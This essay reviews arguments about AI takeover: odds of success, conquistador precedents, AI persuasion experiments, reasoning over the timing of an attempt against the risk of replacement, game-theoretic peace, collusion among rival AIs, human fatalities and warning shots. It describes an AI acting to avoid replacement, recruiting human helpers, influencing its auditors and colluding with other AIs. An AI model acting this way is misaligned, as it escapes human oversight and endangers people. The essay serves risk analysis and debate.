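The psychologist Gary Marcus objects that a machine might win such a conflict but wouldn't be certain to, and that stories like Sable's require a series of improbable events. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that a superintelligence would prepare several ways past each obstacle. Suppose a takeover has five stages, and each plan for a stage has an even chance of working. The takeover succeeds about 3% of the time with one plan per stage, and about 72% of the time with four independent plans per stage. The plans may not be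 independent, though, because discovering one attempt could alert people to the rest. Mowshowitz adds that a large chance of losing to a machine, even without certainty, is reason enough not to build it, which Marcus's objection doesn't address.

History offers some evidence that a small force can win without an overwhelming advantage. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and recruited local people who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro attacked the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers.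 Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have done the same. He thinks the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. An AI with a similar advantage might win human allies. The takeover would then look like a war between groups of people, and the winning side's AI advisers would end up in charge.

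Critics replied that the conquests owed much to disease. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Albuquerque succeeded without a plague, which supports Kokotajlo's view. But Pizarro arrived during both a civil war and a plague, and smallpox killed many people on all sides in Mexico. Unlike the conquistadors, a machine would also start out dependent on its opponents for chips and electricity. The conquerors wanted subjects to rule, so their victories are evidence that people could lose control, not that they would die out.

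Another objection is that planning can't replace experiments, factories and time. Kraus thinks it is unclear how quickly a superintelligence could develop new weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would run advanced simulations, learn all it could from existing data, design technology that works despite any remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Suppose people would need four years of thinking and six years of experiments and construction to develop a weapon. A machine that thought instantly would need only the six years. If it could also skip half of the physical work and do the rest twice as fast, it would need 18 months. Kraus accepts that such methods could save a lot of time, but doubts they would make self-copying factories easy to invent, especially for a machine only moderately better than people.

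This objection is strongest against stories that depend on new physical technology. Kokotajlo suggests that better software might be enough, for example software that flies military drones, breaks into computers, analyses intelligence and spreads propaganda. But a machine that won this way would still depend on human workers to run the power stations and chip factories until robots could do it.

Kraus also lists ways to make a takeover harder. AI companies could protect their models from theft and take warning signs more seriously, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read everything a more powerful system writes.

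### How persuasive AI is now

A machine without factories might persuade people to do its physical work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive today's AI systems are in four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

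| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

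In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered a second survey five to ten months later.

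The researchers in these experiments arranged a conversation about the subject, but a machine trying to persuade people in secret can't count on the subject coming up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. These shifts are equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point change could easily be due to chance.

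The covert chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it do so. Participants whose habits gave it more chances to raise the subject heard more of its arguments but were no more persuaded. On average, participants with the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it. A determined company or machine might do better, since Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot restrained instructions and didn't train it to be persuasive.

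Neither study comes close to showing that AI can persuade people to give it control of the world. Shifting average opinion by 13 points is much easier than getting an engineer to disable a safeguard. But a machine wouldn't have to convince everyone. If one person in 10,000 would help, it could recruit 100 people by approaching a million. The other 999,900 could report it, so it would have to be very good at choosing whom to approach. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it, who have little choice but to read what it writes.

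### Whether it would try

Instrumental convergence gives a machine with large aims a reason to seek control, but it could lose everything if it tried and failed. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the things that stop people from exploiting a decisive advantage wouldn't stop a machine. One is people's reluctance to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

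Suppose a bet has a 60% chance of doubling one unit of resources and a 40% chance of losing it. If people value r units at √r, the bet is worth about 0.85 to them (0.6 × √2), so they would refuse it and keep the unit, which is worth 1. A machine that values resources in proportion to their amount would value the bet at 1.2 and take it. If the machine valued resources as people do in this example, it would take the bet only if the chance of doubling were at least 71%. How reckless a machine would be therefore depends on its particular goals, not only on its indifference to people.

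A machine trying to gain control also has to decide when to act. Suppose it has a 40% chance of success now and would have an 80% chance next year if it is still running, and that only control is of any use to it. If there is a 10% chance that people will replace it during the year, waiting gives it a 72% chance of success (0.9 × 0.8), so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 60%, waiting gives it only a 32% chance, so it acts now. Companies often replace their models, which could lead a machine to act while it is still likely to fail.

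Both sides might do better by making peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the Virginia Law Review, argue that under current law people and AI systems will probably find themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. In this kind of game, each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to war. Here is a simple example, with the machine's payoff first:

| | People keep the peace | People attack |
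|---|---|---|
| **Machine keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Machine attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people don't attack, the machine's payoff is 4 for attacking and 3 for not attacking. If people attack, its payoff is 1 for attacking and 0 for not attacking. People face the same payoffs. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, as companies can. If trade then raised each side's payoff from mutual peace to 5, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, though each would still attack if it expected the other to. This could help a lot while the sides are evenly matched. But if the machine became strong enough to take everything while losing almost nothing, attacking might give it more than 5.

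Rival AI systems might also hold a superintelligence back. Kraus thinks there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time one emerges, and many of them might want to stop any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's online supplement, they suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds for honesty, or jointly build a successor that serves all their goals. People couldn't join such deals because they wouldn't be able to tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Kraus answers that alignment might be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

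In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have a selfish reason to respect human property. If a coalition of AIs seized everything people own, each member would have to wonder whether it would be next. He compares this to Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth that the other 49 states leave alone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody who sees a farmer take a hen's eggs concludes that the farmer will rob his neighbours. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and predict that its human residents would soon hold nearly all the power.

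Which comparison fits better may depend on how much the AIs differ in capability. If they are all about equally capable and far above people, they can easily agree on a rule that protects only AIs. If some are vastly more capable than others, the weaker ones have reason to defend human property too, because the strongest might exclude them next.

Rivalry among AIs can also make things worse. Mowshowitz relays an argument that several similarly powerful AIs would leave less room for error and make it harder to invest in safety. Disunity among attackers also doesn't always save the people they attack. Kokotajlo notes that the conquistadors fought one another during their conquests and still won.

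### Whether people would then die

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of humanity but thinks extinction is unlikely. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks a machine's industrial growth is unlikely to kill people merely as a side effect unless they lose all power almost instantly, because they would otherwise fight back.

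One reason to expect survivors is that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country ends up with the same amount of food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

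But Yudkowsky points out that the calculation assumes both countries go on existing, and ignores the possibility that one could seize the other's land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If seizing Sylvania's land would save it five, Freedonia would be better off doing that. A superintelligence could probably get far more out of the earth's land and sunlight than people could offer in exchange for keeping them. Trade should protect people while machines depend on human workers, but probably not once robots can do all the work.

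People might also survive because sparing them would take very little of a superintelligence's resources. A machine that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the earth and lose only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need a reason to pay. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point by noting that hardly anyone keeps a pile of 41 stones at home, though almost anyone could.

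Sparing people would set the machine back more at the beginning, because it would start out on the earth. In *Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast transcript, Yudkowsky says that using all the easily accessible energy on the earth's surface would let the machine colonise space slightly earlier. As in the division of 100 units, a machine that gives people no weight would take even a tiny advantage.

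An indifferent superintelligence might ignore people if killing them were more trouble than it was worth, just as people have never tried to exterminate plankton or jellyfish. But people have wiped out many species whose land they wanted, and a machine that started on Earth would probably want the land people use. People could also build a rival superintelligence, which makes them more dangerous to ignore than plankton.

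Keeping people alive would take few resources. This matters much more if the machine cares about them slightly, and Yudkowsky agrees that a very small amount of concern would be enough. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the earth. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that has picked up from human writing a wish for "free people getting what they want". That wish might be one among billions and still get a billionth of the universe's resources. They mostly guess that AIs won't absorb values this way, because they think doing so is a human quirk that may come from peer pressure and our tribal ancestry.

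Soares adds, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that the AI has to care in the right way. Horses survived the arrival of cars because some people enjoy having them around. An AI might enjoy having something like people around, but prefer puppets made from our atoms. He thinks getting it to prefer actual people is a big alignment problem that nobody knows how to solve.

The reply that an AI might care slightly about people is less convincing than the reply that sparing them would take few resources, because it depends on a guess about what training produces. Good traits have sometimes spread beyond the situations in which models learned them, so a trained system could well end up with some real concern for people. That concern might not survive fierce competition if AIs that protected people fell behind those that didn't. Leaving a gap in its solar collectors so that sunlight reaches Earth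 would hardly slow an AI down, but keeping people safe during a war or a rapid industrial expansion might. An AI that cared slightly about people might also give them bad lives, just as many people care a little about cows, yet people keep many cows in miserable conditions.

### Whether earlier failures would give warning

Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes assume society will build superintelligence without noticing the danger. In their story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of its training, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules. When intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. Kraus expects job losses, autonomous weapons and other visible disruptions to alarm people long before AI is that capable, which he thinks could lead governments to act.

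Events since his review support both sides. In November 2026, AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and by then some people who build AI had publicly warned that it could kill everyone. But OpenAI seems to have taken several days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which makes the story's confused investigators more believable.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warnings would help much, because "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks that claim would need a book of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that safety methods that work on a weak AI may fail on one that can kill everyone, just as a spacecraft that passes its tests on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus suspects they are assuming a sudden jump in ability, like the one from chimpanzees to people. Mowshowitz denies that their case depends on a jump. He is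 right that even if machines improve gradually, one of them will be the first that could defeat humanity. But in that case the machine just before it would be very similar, so tests on that earlier machine would be much more informative.

The value of a warning depends on what people do with it. Suppose each attempted takeover has a chance s of success, and after each failure there is a chance f that people fix the problem for good. If they don't fix it, a similar attempt follows. The chance P that some attempt eventually succeeds is then

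P = s + (1 − s)(1 − f)P

which gives P = s / (s + f − sf).

| Chance that each attempt succeeds (s) | P if f is 10% | P if f is 50% | P if f is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 11% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 53% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 91% |

If early attempts to defeat humanity are weak, responding well to them keeps the total risk close to that of the first attempt, but the response hardly matters if the first attempt is likely to succeed. A patient machine would try to give no warning and wait until its chances were good, so early failures would come mostly from machines that were badly informed or expected people to replace them soon.

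As Thorstad argued, a slower rise in ability would weaken the claim that a machine could take control, because rivals and defenders would have time to catch up. People could also use the time to negotiate the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want, under which countries would monitor most high-performance AI chips and stop any work that could lead to superintelligence.

Slow progress would do less to weaken the claims that a machine would try to defeat humanity and that people would die. It might give people time to learn how to make machines care about them. But if people failed at that, an indifferent machine that arrived in 2060 would have no more reason to leave them sunlight than one that arrived in 2028.

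Slow progress could even make a takeover easier. Mowshowitz expects people to put AI in charge without the AI having to push them. After decades of this, an AI might already control most of what it needed, including robots that had replaced human workers, so it would no longer have to keep those workers alive.
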